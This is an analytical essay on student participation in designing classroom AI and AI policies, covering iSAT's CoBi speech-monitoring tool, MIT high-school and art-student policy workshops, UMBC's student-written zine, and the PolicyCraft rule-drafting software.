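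Chang, Wong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Co-design Partners as Transformative Learners* that people who have only known a rigid institution need to see another way of living before they can design for it. In *Expansive Participatory AI*, Chang and Dudy (2022) report on a workshop built around a 70-person student cooperative. Students made model spaces out of junk and imagined a machine that would bring their dreams to life as they described them. Nobody could build the machine at the time, but the researchers expected generative AI to make it more feasible.

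A more practical idea came from a resident of the cooperative whose role was "community builder". D'Mello and colleagues say that students liked the thought of an AI that helped a group keep the agreements it had made. After many more design sessions, including interviews with teachers and students, the idea became the Community Builder, or CoBi, which looks for signs in students' conversation that they are keeping their class's agreements.

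The table compares what students asked for, mostly in the 2021 workshop, with the software.

| What students asked for | What became of it |
|---|---|
| No reporting of private talk to teachers | Teachers see totals for the whole class, plus selected remarks |
| Classmates who take group work seriously | CoBi looks for replies, encouragement and requests for ideas |
| Help with questions they were embarrassed to ask | CoBi looks for pupils helping each other but does not answer questions |
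| Equity within the group | A "being equitable" agreement, still in development in 2025 |
| Links to jobs and local organisations | Left for future work |
| A matcher for friends or work partners | Not part of CoBi |
| An off switch and a choice of personalities | Absent from the institute's 2023 description of CoBi |

The first row is the clearest case of a refusal that changed the design. An earlier plan would have sent teachers statistics and sample remarks from each group. Chang et al. give the example of a skilled collaborator who might draw a quiet classmate into the conversation by complaining about a teacher's harsh marking. CoBi could count this as good collaboration and then show the complaint to the teacher. The researchers decided instead to give teachers only class totals, and to ask a group's permission before showing its remarks to anyone else.

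Under this compromise, a teacher who sees only class totals can't tell which group needs help, and Chang et al. concede that, for teaching, it "leaves something to be desired". The promise to ask permission is also less firm than the restriction to totals. Chang et al. describe it as a planned design, and in the 2023 version the teacher could reveal the top-ranked remarks to the class, with no mention of asking the group first. Classmates might well recognise who had made them.

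Students had less influence over what counts as good collaboration. CoBi's four agreements (respect, equity, commitment to the community and moving the group's thinking forward) come from OpenSciEd, an existing science curriculum. In 2021, one student opened a discussion by saying that collaboration should be about "equity not equality". Chang et al. match this remark to the respect agreement. Equity is the only agreement that CoBi could not yet detect.

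### How CoBi processes speech

Breideband, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *The Community Builder (CoBi)*, describe the process:

1. Pupils write examples of each agreement in their own words and enter them into CoBi.
2. As they work, a microphone on each group's table streams their talk to a cloud server in ten-second pieces. The equipment can also record video.
3. Whisper, a speech-recognition system made by OpenAI, turns the sound into text.
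4. Three language models, one for each working agreement, estimate the probability that the text contains an example of it. CoBi counts anything above 0.5 as a "noticing".
5. CoBi adds up the noticings from all groups and displays them as a chart or as a tree that grows flowers.
6. Afterwards, the class discusses the results, and the teacher can reveal the highest-ranked noticings, including any that CoBi got wrong.

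The pupils' own examples help select which noticings appear on screen. But the models learned to recognise respect from labels that researchers had applied using an existing scheme for rating collaboration. For example, apologies and compliments count as respectful.

Chandler, Breideband and colleagues, in *Computational Modeling of Collaborative Discourse to Enable Feedback and Reflection* (2024), tested the models on 100 five-minute recordings of 164 pupils in Colorado middle schools. They measured speech recognition by its word error rate:

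word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) / words actually spoken

The average word error rate for pupils was 68.9%, or about seven errors for every ten words. Children's speech is hard for speech recognition systems, and a single microphone picked up two to four pupils in a noisy room. When Chandler and colleagues kept only the utterances with confidence scores above the 40th percentile, the rate fell to 32.6%.

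The language models performed better than one might expect despite these errors. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a real example of an agreement above a remark that was not one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.67 and 0.84. These scores are good enough to start a class discussion but would be a poor basis for judging a pupil.

The study cannot show whether CoBi is less accurate for some groups of pupils, because the researchers did not collect individual pupils' demographic information. They say only that the districts' make-up suggests a diverse sample. This is a serious gap for a project that recruited its co-designers by race and taught them about bias in AI. Filtering by confidence could make any disparity worse. If Whisper assigned lower confidence to its transcripts of pupils with a particular accent, the filter would discard more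 of what they said, and the overall error rate would still fall. Nobody could tell from the class totals whose compliments were missing.

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that communities should help define what counts as correct when developers label speech, and should be able to withdraw their recordings. It also says that a community may not want a system to recognise or record some speech at all, for privacy or to resist surveillance. The students who wanted an AI to stay out of their love lives were asking for something similar.

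iSAT is moving towards collecting more. Breideband and colleagues plan to add gestures, posture and eye gaze, partly to be fairer to pupils who communicate in different ways. CoBi also belongs to a larger set of research tools, some of which re-identify people or classify talk as on-topic or off-topic. D'Mello and colleagues want AI partners whose users "do not feel like they are being surveilled or monitored". That is a goal for pupils' feelings, and software could meet it while recording everything they say. One student in 2021, Riley, worried that pupils would end up "helping the agent become a better robot". The institute does use recordings from classrooms to train its models, although Chandler and colleagues analysed only pupils who had agreed and whose parents had consented.

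The institute's first published classroom test involved one teacher and 23 pupils. The pupils felt positive about CoBi listening to them. But when they saw their results, they looked for faults in their own behaviour ("we need to do better next time") and did not consider that CoBi might be wrong. They trusted it too much, given how unreliable its speech recognition was. Revealing the noticings is supposed to teach pupils to question the software, but in this small test it does not seem to have been enough.

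CoBi has since spread. The institute more than doubled the number of its partner districts between its fourth and fifth years, according to a University of Colorado Boulder newsletter.

### Auditing a finished system

Students can also influence AI by testing it after someone else has built it. In an algorithm audit, people feed a system chosen inputs and compare its outputs, which can reveal bias without access to the code. Luis Morales-Navarro, Yasmin Kafai and other researchers have been adapting the method for teenagers. *Youth as Advisors in Participatory Design* (Noh, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes how three teenagers aged 16 to 18 spent two hours advising computer science teachers and researchers on lessons about auditing generative AI.

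Pupils could fill the gap in the institute's own tests by auditing CoBi. In a hypothetical audit, they could check whether it mishears classmates who speak Spanish at home.

1. Ten pupils who speak Spanish at home and ten who do not each read the same 100 words into the same microphone.
2. The auditors compare Whisper's text with the script and count the errors. Suppose they find an average of 15 errors in one group and 30 in the other.
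3. They repeat the test with new scripts and with recorded classroom noise, to check that the difference is not a fluke.
4. They run both sets of transcripts through CoBi's language models. If the scripts contain five compliments, does each group get credit for all five?

The last step matters because the models tolerate some errors, so a gap in transcription might not produce a gap in the results. If it did, the pupils would have found a fault that no workshop could have found in 2021, before CoBi existed. Audits also work on commercial products whose makers never invited students to help. Affected students can test what a model does without seeing its training data, which partly addresses the problem of secrecy that Madaio raises.

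Auditors usually don't question a system's purpose, so an AI that reported every off-task pupil with equal accuracy, whatever their accent, could pass. Students would need to reject it before the audit, as they did at iSAT. Auditors also need someone with the power to fix the problems they find.

### Did participation change the system?

CoBi differs from the institute's original idea in two ways that match what students said. It supports agreements, whereas the original plan was to keep students on track. It also withholds group-level results from teachers. It is harder to show that students caused these changes.

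The institute's accounts of CoBi's origin differ in emphasis. D'Mello and colleagues credit the visit to the cooperative, Breideband and colleagues credit a series of workshops, and Chang and colleagues credit the discussions in July 2021. The accounts are compatible, because one workshop could have discredited the policing idea and another could have produced its replacement. But all three come from the people who ran the project. Facilitators also prompted the students' change of mind, after lessons on how technology takes on society's biases. The researchers were already worried about surveillance and might have dropped the stricter design without the students.

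Chang and Philip's team describe their approach as consistent with the highest level of participation in Hart's model. That seems too generous, because Hart reserves that level for projects that children start, and iSAT started this one, chose classroom collaboration as its subject and decided what to build. iSAT did commit in advance to responding to the findings, so "consulted and informed", with some decisions shared, is a safer description. The designers were also older than the intended users, as everyone in the 2021 workshop was at high school and CoBi is for middle-school pupils.

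The institute's next steps also raise doubt about how much influence students have. Chang et al. observe that students' wish for confidentiality makes it harder to build the AI that students imagined. They hope to make students more willing to share by training teachers to respond with care and teaching students how CoBi handles data. More trustworthy teachers would give students good reason to relax their limits, but if students share more merely because they are used to the microphones, the institute will have changed them to suit the system.

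*Co-Designing AI technologies with Youth*, a 2026 conference paper that appears to describe the same programme, concludes that including users in design is "not sufficient" and may worsen inequities. According to the paper, some of the workshops' own activities led students to design for the "other".

A proper test would compare teams that work with students to teams that work only with teachers and researchers. Several teams could receive the same brief, budget and deadline, with half assigned at random to each approach. Each approach would need more than one team, because any two teams differ in talent and taste. People who did not know which teams had included students would judge the designs, and pupils would then try them in class. The trial should measure how well groups worked together, how many errors the software made for different speakers, and how often pupils ignored it or switched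 it off. In *A Feasibility and Implementation Integrity Study of the Community Builder (CoBi)*, Breideband, Bush and colleagues (2025) address the earlier question of whether schools can use the tool as intended.

Such an experiment would be expensive. As a cheaper check, designers could publish their plan before students see it, then log every change, who asked for it and every request they turned down. NSF iSAT could try this at its next Learning Futures Workshop, which it describes as an annual event.

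## High-school students designing AI tools and school policies

The students who worked with iSAT contributed ideas to one institute's software. *How can we learn and use AI at the same time?* (Pu, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop, led by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 17 high-school students invented their own AI tools and then wrote school rules for AI. The students had complete control over their designs, but the paper mentions no school or company that had agreed to consider the results, so the students had no power to put them into effect.

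### From sticky notes to a policy

The workshop had seven steps:

1. The students did icebreakers and filled in a survey about their experience with generative AI and how their schools used it.
2. The researchers explained how ChatGPT predicts the next word, what training data is and how to look for bias. The students listed ways that schools already use AI, along with its benefits and risks.
3. Each student wrote concerns on sticky notes. Together they sorted the notes into six themes: bias, misinformation, crime and plagiarism, over-reliance, false accusations of cheating, and AI taking over the world.
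4. They merged bias with misinformation and split into four groups by interest. Nobody chose the AI takeover. Each group designed a tool for its problem, using four worksheets.
5. Everyone discussed the tools' benefits, drawbacks and side effects.
6. Each group wrote a school policy to deal with one drawback of AI, which did not have to come from its own tool. The researchers showed them a policy on another subject as a model.
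7. The students filled in a second survey.

The first two worksheets did not involve AI. On the first, students described a problem they had faced in their own education, what they had tried, why it was hard to solve and what a "magic tool" would do about it. On the second, they wrote a scenario with characters who use the tool. On the third, they worked out how generative AI could power the tool, what data it would need and which devices it would run on. The fourth was for a three-minute skit, which the group performed to see how the tool might affect its users and other people.

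This order helps students start from a problem they know, but every group had to finish with an AI tool. The worksheets had no place for a group to say that its problem needed smaller classes, or no AI at all. Pu and colleagues also say that the concerns in step 3 came entirely from the students, because the facilitators avoided suggesting any. That claim is a little strong, since the students had just seen a presentation that covered bias.

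### What the four groups produced

| Problem | Tool | School policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | A browser extension that checks AI answers against trusted sources and adds citations | Students may use AI to develop ideas but not as a source in their work |
| Crime and plagiarism | A supply of verified information that libraries manage and the government approves | Teachers who use AI for feedback must follow standard rubrics and spend a minimum time on it |
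| Over-reliance | A tutor that adapts to each student and gives hints | Schools must get parents' consent for AI in class |
| False accusations | A tool that reports students' AI use to teachers and lets them decide what students can use it for | AI tools must delete students' data when they no longer need it |

The first group hoped that AI could "fix bias", but decided this was impossible because the people who write the data and train the models are biased too. It settled for AI that recognises bias. Its browser extension is better suited to misinformation than to bias, because biased advice can contain no factual claim to check, as when an AI tool advises a pupil to make a story about her grandmother "more universally relatable".

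The second group divided control of its tool because it did not fully trust the government. One student said the library could still protect someone if officials decided that violating that person's privacy served the greater good. To enforce the group's policy for teachers, a school would have to monitor them at work, but the group also wanted to limit this to their screens while grading, or to their chats with the AI.

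The group working on false accusations wanted to replace AI detectors with a record of what students had actually done. Its tool would help a student wrongly accused of getting the school's chatbot to write her essay, but not one wrongly accused of using a different chatbot, because the record covers only the school's. The group worried that students would feel "spied on", so it included a policy on deleting data. One option it suggested was to delete the record at the end of the course, but a student accused after that could no longer use it as evidence. None of the four policies gives an accused student a hearing or an appeal.

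### One group's design, step by step

The paper's title came from the group that worked on over-reliance. On its first worksheet, the group described its problem as "How can people learn and use AI at the same time?" Its members had tried limiting their use of ChatGPT or saving it as a last resort. The difficulties they listed were holding yourself accountable, the time it takes, and the wide variety of AI models. One of their ideas for a magic tool would limit the number of questions a student could ask on a topic and reward self-accountability.

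They then designed a tutor that would use a student's past exchanges to find out what she didn't know. It would set her exercises in logical deduction and offer hints. The tutor would have to keep a record of her weaknesses. One member warned that such data could leak or be misused, so the group required clear consent and temporary storage. Many students at the workshop liked the idea of deleting the data after graduation unless the student agreed to let the tool keep it.

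Since most high-school students are under 18, the group's policy required schools to ask parents before using AI in class. The group asked how a school could give the same education to students whose parents refuse, but did not find an answer. If the parents of three students in a class of 25 refuse, for example, the teacher must either prepare a second version of the lesson or let those three miss part of it.

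The tutor resembles GPT Tutor, which gave hints in the Turkish experiment and avoided the learning loss that an ordinary chatbot caused. So the students' idea was good, at least for someone who wants to learn. But one member described AI as a "last resort" that the pressure of school made unavoidable. Hints don't give a student more time before a deadline, and a student who is short of time can open another chatbot. The group had listed the variety of models as a difficulty, but its tutor doesn't solve that problem. Parental consent wouldn't help either, because the policy covers AI in the classroom and students can use chatbots at home.

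Nobody built the tutor, so there is no evidence of whether students would use it or learn from it.

### What the researchers made of it

Pu and colleagues wanted to give developers more practical advice than they could find in guidance from UNESCO and the US Department of Education, neither of which had designed its guidance with students. They drew up six guidelines, which include these recommendations:

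- Ask students for consent, store data for as short a time as possible and teach them about privacy.
- Let students disclose how they used AI, and show them the information that AI detectors use to assess their work.
- Make tools work on basic devices, with poor internet connections and in several languages.
- Help schools to train teachers continually, with students as "AI Ambassadors" who work alongside them.
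- Get students to use their own skills before they rely on AI.

The students themselves preferred hints and wanted schools to pay teachers for AI training and hold it during school hours. The researchers added other parts, such as the ambassadors.

The evidence for the guideline on devices is weaker than it looks. All four groups said their tools should work on different devices, but they had to fill in a worksheet that asked about devices. Pu and colleagues conclude that students put accessibility ahead of speed and computing power, but the paper describes no exercise in which students had to give up speed for accessibility. The researchers also found that students would rather fix AI systems than learn to cope with bad ones. That may be true, but the students had spent much of the workshop designing AI systems, which may have influenced their preference.

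The surveys measured what students thought they had gained. Before the workshop, 7 of the 17 said they felt knowledgeable about how schools could use generative AI, and afterwards 15 did. Thirteen said they understood AI tools better, and nine said the same of AI policies. Eight felt more positive about AI tools, and three felt more negative. Most said they would like to stay involved by helping school administrators with AI policy, for example by talking to a superintendent.

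These results are encouraging for a workshop, but the study had no knowledge test or comparison group. The published survey results do not cover trust, though students talked about it in the discussions. They feared that false accusations would damage their trust in teachers, and they also saw a risk in trusting teachers too much. One student said that a teacher could normally be relied on for a valid source, but worried that the teacher might unknowingly pass on a bad one from an AI tool.

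### Who was in the room

Pu and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists for students interested in AI or robotics, invited everyone who signed up and gave each a $50 gift card. All but one had used generative AI before. Ten of the 17 (59%) went to private schools, compared with the national figure of 18.1% that the paper cites. Ten were Asian, three were Black, three were white and one was American Indian or Alaska Native. The participant table lists no Hispanic or Latino students and does not cover income, disability or first language.

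The paper nevertheless calls the students' perspectives "underrepresented", arguing that designers and researchers rarely involve high-school students. This is a broad use of the word, and even then the claim needs some qualification. *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026) says that earlier work on designing generative AI for classrooms mostly involved high-school and college students. iSAT had worked with high-school students in 2021, and two of Pu's co-authors had helped run Ali, Ravi and colleagues' *Constructing Dreams using Generative AI* (2024), an 80-minute workshop in which 34 high-school students discussed whether schools should allow AI for assignments. Teenagers may still be uncommon in design research, and they certainly seldom sit on the committees that buy software.

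The workshop is therefore fair evidence that teenagers can raise points that adults designing school AI might miss, but it can't show what underrepresented students in the narrower sense would say. Black teenagers report more false accusations than other teenagers. Pu and colleagues do not give results by ethnicity, so it is unclear whether any of the three Black students joined the group on false accusations. One student pointed out that detectors could harm international students "because of the way they were taught to write". A student accused for that reason might have asked for something else, such as a hearing.

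The workshop also does not show what high-school students typically think. Its participants strongly opposed banning generative AI, partly because they expected to need it at work, but they subscribed to a mailing list about AI and so could be expected to hold this view.

### Art students and the price of a picture

For *Situating Youth Agency in Designing AI & Art Policies* (2026), Ali, Abodayeh and colleagues worked with a different group, 94 students in grades 7 to 11, most of them interested in art. They ran two workshops in person and two on Zoom. The policy activity took three hours of a 25-hour course on art and AI. The two studies are not entirely independent, because the MIT researcher Cynthia Breazeal worked on both, and the MIT Media Lab lists both Ali and Pu as staff for a similar workshop.

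Before writing policies, the students made art with AI and discussed cases such as artists' lawsuits against AI companies. The instructor asked who makes the rules for AI, and explained that a good policy is short, clear and practical, and considers everyone it affects. Each group then chose one of five topics: AI in creative industries, AI in individual artists' work, the use of online art to train AI, the profits from AI-generated art, or AI in their own classroom. Every member proposed a policy, the group agreed on one, and a spokesperson presented it to the class. Ali and colleagues report 13 groups of four to six students, which would account for at most 78 of the 94 students.

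All but one of the groups considered several stakeholders, and eight explained how to carry out their policies. One group required creative works to be at least 60% original and at most 40% AI-generated, with the share clearly stated. Companies that broke its rules would have their work taken down and pay a fine. Every group that discussed individual artists accepted AI as a source of ideas and feedback, and two ruled out using it for a whole project.

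The students mostly favoured artists, but disagreed about how much of the profits they should get. One group gave the original artist 50%, the person who used the AI tool 40% and the tool's creator 10%, reasoning that without artists "the whole system will crumble". Another group considered who had spent the most time on the work, and gave the artist 40% and the AI company 60% plus all the rights. A third could not agree and asked the whole class to vote on the split. One student wanted users' pay to depend on the effort they put into the prompt. A classmate replied that buyers would soon tire of effortless pictures, so the market would reward effort anyway. Two students thought that perhaps nobody should profit.

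The students disagreed most sharply over training data. One group insisted that AI companies get permission for every work they use. Another wanted to let companies use everything online as long as the artists kept some ownership. One of its members asked why artists could use the internet to sell their art if others could not use it "to make their programs". The first group objected that the second group's proposal would be hard to carry out. The two groups eventually agreed that companies could train on anything, but that artists must approve the final picture and get a share of the money.

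That compromise works if a picture has one identifiable source. Suppose a picture sells for $100, artists are due half, and the model learned from the work of a million artists. If they share equally, each gets five thousandths of a cent, and any one of them might be able to block the sale. A lawyer or an engineer working with the students could easily have pointed this out, and the students might well have found a better rule. Ali and colleagues plan to have students work with policymakers and AI designers.

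These students were future artists, which also matters. One supported paying artists by saying, "I sell art too." In the 2024 workshop, whose participants came from science and technology programmes in the United States and India, one student thought the money from an AI-generated picture should go to the "coder who made the algorithm". One remark is weak evidence, but a policy workshop for young programmers could easily reach a different split.

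The students were much less assertive about their own classrooms. One group would forbid students to use AI to get answers in tests, let them use it to understand a question, and monitor anyone who did. The group did not say who would monitor them or how to keep the monitoring fair. When students in one workshop discussed who should make policies on AI, they named AI companies, teachers, school boards, the government and artists, but not students, even though they had just been writing policies themselves.

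Ali and colleagues suggest that students see themselves differently as artists because money is at stake. Or perhaps few of the students had ever seen pupils make a school rule. The students at iSAT similarly struggled to imagine collaboration beyond what they knew from school. In Pu's workshop, by contrast, one group wrote rules for its teachers. Those students were older on average and had a model policy to work from, which may have helped.

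The paper gives the art students' gender (54 girls and 40 boys), grade, interest in art and general location, Greater Boston. It does not report their race, income, disability or first language. These details would have been useful because Ali's (2025) doctoral thesis on the same curriculum, *Artificial Intelligence Tools, Curricula, and Agents for Creative Learning*, aimed to make AI more accessible to children from groups underrepresented in science and technology. *Designing Characters with AI* (Ali, Jakubowicz and colleagues, 2025), which seems to draw on the same series of workshops, gives one example of what they might have shown. It left one student out of its analysis because the student had limited English and needed separate teaching. The materials could be translated, but most of the sample code was in English.

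### From a workshop to a classroom

Ali and colleagues did not try to apply the students' policies, but the activity has spread. According to MIT RAISE (2025), the university's programme for AI education, the art workshops grew into a curriculum that students from two Boston high schools had used by June 2025. Schools have therefore adopted policy-writing as a lesson, but not necessarily the policies that students wrote. One of the Boston students decided not to use generative AI because of the energy and water that data centres consume.

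*Emergent Technology, Emergent Critique* (Ojeda-Ramirez, Durall Gazulla and Peppler, 2026) describes a smaller project in California that paired three Latino 11th-graders with three of their own teachers, who could use the results. Their public high school's students are 98% Latino. Over five weekly 90-minute sessions, each pair planned a teaching unit involving generative AI. The researchers began every session by discussing a dilemma, such as bias in college admissions. One student, Klaus (a pseudonym), liked these discussions and proposed opening a science-fiction unit with them, so that classmates would learn about AI's water use and other drawbacks before using AI. His teacher agreed and said the format matched what the school's administrators wanted.

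In another pair, a design teacher asked her student Violeta how restaurants might use a chatbot. Violeta suggested customer service, dietary requests and loyalty programmes, but said AI could not replace much else because a restaurant is "all about the people that make it". The teacher built the next part of the unit on Violeta's answer.

These students had more direct influence than the 17 in Pu's workshop because they worked with the teacher who would give the lessons. That teacher also taught and presumably graded them, so disagreeing could be awkward. Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues saw little sign of teachers reasserting their authority, though it is hard to know from three pairs how often that would hold. The teachers came with their own plans for bringing AI into their subjects, so the students mainly shaped how to teach with it. The study covers the planning sessions and participant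 interviews, but does not follow the units into lessons with other students.

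## University students writing the rules for their own courses

In a few American university courses, students have drafted the AI rules themselves, and some of those rules have taken effect.

*Participatory, not Punitive*, by Kaoru Seki, Manisha Vijay and Yasmine Kotturi, gives the fullest account. It describes three workshops held in spring 2025 at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), a minority-serving institution, which is one that enrols a large share of students from minority groups. In the workshops, students wrote ten recommendations and turned them into a booklet.

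### Three Fridays without the professor

All the participants had taken Kotturi's graduate course in human-centred design the previous autumn. Its policy, which was to be strictly enforced, let them "use AI lightly" if they handed in their chat logs. Ten of the 21 students on the course filled in a screening form, and the researchers chose eight with varied marks, degrees and habits of AI use. Each earned $220 for 11 hours. The researchers later interviewed three of the eight, as well as two students who had declined to join because of their dissenting views on AI or their timetables.

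The booklet credits students by name, so the paper reports little more than their degrees to protect their identities. Four said English was not their primary language. The study therefore provides some evidence about second-language students, but it doesn't show how many participants were, for example, Black or disabled, and we can't infer that from the university's status.

Seki and Vijay, graduate students with no part in grading, led the sessions. Kotturi never had access to the recordings and saw the transcripts only after Seki and Vijay had removed identifying details. In a course of 21 students, a professor might still recognise a former student from an anecdote, but the course was over by then.

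In the first workshop, the students spent 70 minutes discussing how they really used AI, first in pairs and then as a group. A guest from the university's AI committee then came in to present a campus survey, and left before the drafting began. The leaders offered 24 topics. Each student picked five and wrote a rule for each, using a worksheet that asked for a problem, a classroom situation and a short policy statement. The research team then condensed the 40 drafts into ten. In the second workshop, students began turning the rules into pages of the booklet. In the third, they tried to follow the rules while redesigning an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Grammarly, and could propose changes to any rule that had caused trouble.

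The researchers influenced the result more than the phrase "student-driven" suggests. One of their 24 topics was titled "Hypocrisy in Faculty Use", which implied the expected answer. Students could add topics, but only one did. The team also checked the drafts against published research. For example, one student had proposed allowing AI only in the later stages of a design project. The researchers compared this with evidence that AI can help with early ideas, and the final recommendation on brainstorming accepts its use.

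The study is a detailed account of one small group. The three researchers labelled passages in the discussion transcripts and grouped 1,051 initial labels into 23 categories. Like many studies of this kind, this one did not calculate how often the researchers agreed on a label. Two of them had also led the discussions they were interpreting.

### What students admitted

One student had sometimes used ChatGPT to do 80% to 90% of an assignment on Kotturi's course, and had been afraid to cite all of it. Another, on a different course, had pasted a discussion question into an AI tool on a day when they weren't "feeling it" and submitted the answer. The teacher could tell the student hadn't written it, but still gave it 80 out of 100. A third said classmates had used ChatGPT for an assignment that asked them to criticise an AI's perspective. Most of the participants worried that they relied on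 AI too much, and they blamed deadlines and habit.

Students hid their AI use because they knew or suspected that it broke the rules, or felt guilty about needing help. They were also reluctant to ask what a rule meant, in case the question sounded like a confession. A lecturer who gets no questions about an AI policy could therefore easily assume, wrongly, that students understand it.

Nobody ran the same discussion with a professor in the room, so the study can't show how much the safeguards contributed, though several participants said such open conversations were unusual. What they revealed also supports the argument from knowledge, because Kotturi could not have learned from chat logs what her students had been too frightened to write in them.

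Students had lost some respect for the rules because enforcement was uneven. One student recalled classmates who passed a video assignment even though they used AI, which the assignment explicitly prohibited. The student expected them to ignore the next warning too.

After the workshops, participants said they used AI more deliberately. One described treating it as a partner for questioning assumptions, and another had started to consult it repeatedly during a task instead of asking once for an answer. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it rests on what a few students said about themselves, partly using metaphors from the design exercise, such as AI as a "co-agent" or a "team coach". The researchers did not compare the students' work or chat histories from before and after the workshops.

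### What the recommendations reveal

The students wanted to replace chat logs with a two- or three-sentence summary of how and why they had used AI. They found logs tedious, and some AI tools don't produce them. Fear of being penalised seems to have mattered at least as much. One student complained that you could lose marks for citing AI that had edited a single line, and that citing it for a whole project would be disastrous. *Wording Matters* (2026), which includes the views of 20 students, similarly found that their willingness to disclose AI use depended on the consequences they expected and the stigma attached to it.

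A shorter form does not remove those consequences, and it is easier to leave something out of three sentences than out of a log. One student defended logs for roughly this reason, arguing that even a grader who only skimmed them would notice warning signs. Another avoided the work altogether by telling the AI to read the citation policy and cite itself.

The students also expected lecturers to be as open about their AI use as students had to be. Much like Ella Stapleton in her complaint at Northeastern, they reasoned that they were paying for a professor's knowledge. One said that a lecturer who used AI to teach should "get your Ph.D. revoked", though the same student accepted it for grammar and formatting. One of the leaders suggested that if AI saves lecturers time on routine work, they should spend it on one-to-one teaching. That would take more work than disclosure, which lecturers could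 handle with a line in the syllabus, as Boston University's *Generative AI Guidelines for Classroom Use* already recommend.

The group wanted English learners to be encouraged to have AI refine their writing and explain each change. Participants working in a second language said their limited vocabulary made their writing sound simpler than their ideas, and that they almost needed AI's help to write at an academic level. A classmate worried that they might accept wording that was wrong or didn't say what they meant, and so learn mistakes. Asking AI to explain its changes partly addresses this. The recommendation differs sharply from Australian Catholic University's rule, which counted unauthorised use of translation and paraphrasing tools as misconduct.

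It also conflicts with the students' own limit on AI use, which was 50% of any assignment. One student had wanted 30%, and two thought the percentage was irrelevant if the ideas were the student's own. The group settled on 50% as a compromise, but nobody could say what the percentage measured. If a student writes a 1,000-word essay in imperfect English and AI replaces 600 of her words without changing her ideas, she has broken the limit by word count, even though the other recommendation encourages this use. By the same measure, a classmate who gets his thesis and outline from AI but writes every sentence himself has used 0% AI.

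Students ran into the same problem when they tried the rule out. One had already planned a design and used AI only to skip the dragging and dropping. The student called this "streamlining, not outsourcing", but the design might still have counted as mostly AI work. Another student said the rule made no sense without examples of what less than half looks like. The art students in Greater Boston who capped AI at 40% of a creative work would have faced the same difficulty.

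The trial improved the recommendation on equal access. The first version required everyone to use the same tool and model, so that nobody could buy an advantage. A participant pointed out that this would stop students from using tools they had built themselves. The group changed the rule to guarantee equal access, which protects students who can't afford a subscription but still lets others pay for something better. One student who avoids AI didn't want to help pay for a shared subscription, and compared it to the gym fee the university already charges.

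The other recommendations were for examples of acceptable and unacceptable use in every assignment, practice using AI as workplaces do, checks for bias, more adventurous brainstorming, and permission to use AI to interpret classmates' feedback. Some were hard to put into practice. One participant said that checking for bias was slow without tools for it, while another simply asked the AI whether its answer was biased.

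### From a booklet to a rule

The students published their recommendations as a zine, a type of cheap, self-published booklet long used by punk, feminist and activist groups. A visual arts professor taught them the form, and each student then made one page by hand and one on a computer. A zine can include things that policy documents usually leave out, such as the sticky notes with dissenting views on the pages about the 50% limit and citing AI. Drawing a rule can also make students think harder about its purpose. For the page on feedback, students first imagined AI as a superhero's shield that deflected harsh comments. They then changed the shield to a filter that would soften the comments but let the useful advice through.

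The team distributed more than 300 copies of the zine. The library archived it and, according to UMBC, added it to a research guide as a set of perspectives for students and faculty to consider. Kotturi adopted the recommendations the next time she taught the course. A computer science professor used the zine to start writing an AI policy with students, and one of the student leaders began working with the library on similar workshops across the campus.

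The paper reports no change to any university rule. Kotturi had the authority to change the rules of her own course and did so, but nobody in charge of the university's rules had promised to respond. Two faculty members in her department at first thought the zine was a way to make students comply. Seki, Vijay and Kotturi criticise surveys and comment forms because institutions can use them to collect students' concerns without acting on them, and an institution can treat a zine the same way.

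In January 2023, when ChatGPT was less than two months old, 47 students in a data ethics course at Boston University began writing a policy on generative AI for their class, and worked on it at every session until they reached a consensus. Brown reports in *Student-Designed Policy on Use of Generative AI Adopted by CDS Faculty* that the university's Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences made it official policy only a few weeks later. The faculty's vote was unanimous, according to Boston University. It helped that the students' professor belonged to the body that could adopt the policy, and that ChatGPT was so new that there were few existing rules to replace.

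### Testing rules on cases

The UMBC students argued about percentages while picturing different assignments. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PolicyCraft*, describe software intended to prevent this kind of confusion. It helps a group find out whether its members disagree about the wording of a rule or about what the rule should allow. The process works like this:

1. An instructor enters a few starting rules and some cases, which are short descriptions of a student using AI.
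2. Students add cases to a rule and label each one according to whether the rule, as written, allows it, forbids it or leaves it unclear.
3. Students vote on whether each case *should* be allowed, whatever the rule says. They see other people's votes only after casting their own.
4. If the label and the majority vote conflict, a yellow alert suggests editing the rule.
5. Anyone can rewrite a rule or propose a new one, and everyone can see the history of changes.
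6. Editing stops, and students vote anonymously for or against each rule.

The rule and cases below come from Kuo and colleagues' illustration, but the votes are invented and assume a class of 20. The starting rule is "Absolutely no use of AI is allowed for writing reading responses."

| Case | Should it be allowed? (yes / no / unsure) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas has AI summarise the key points of a reading | 2 / 16 / 2 | The rule forbids this and the class agrees, so there is no alert |
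| Min, a non-native English speaker, has AI correct her grammar | 15 / 3 / 2 | The rule forbids this but the class would allow it, so an alert appears |
| Sam writes his ideas as bullet points and has AI turn them into a paragraph | 4 / 4 / 12 | Most of the class is unsure, so there is no alert and students need to discuss the case |

A student might then add an exception for help with language, such as grammar correction. Min now follows the rule and Lukas still breaks it, so the class can argue only about Sam.

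A majority that would never have thought of Min's case can vote to protect her once someone adds it. But in a class with few second-language students, perhaps nobody will. If the majority sees her case and votes against her, the software applies the majority's decision.

### Agreement and quality

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft over three days in two elective courses about people and technology, taught by two of the researchers. They randomly split each class in half. One half used the full software, and the other used a version in which students could write, edit and discuss rules but had no tools for adding or voting on cases. Both halves started with the same three rules. Students received credit for taking part, whatever they wrote, and they knew that their rules would inform the official course policy.

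| | Class 1, without case tools | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, without case tools | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules in the final vote | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

To pass, a rule needed "majority support", which meant that its votes in favour had to exceed its votes against by more than half the size of the group. In a group of 20, a vote of 15 to 5 would fail.

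Entropy measures how evenly a vote is split:

entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

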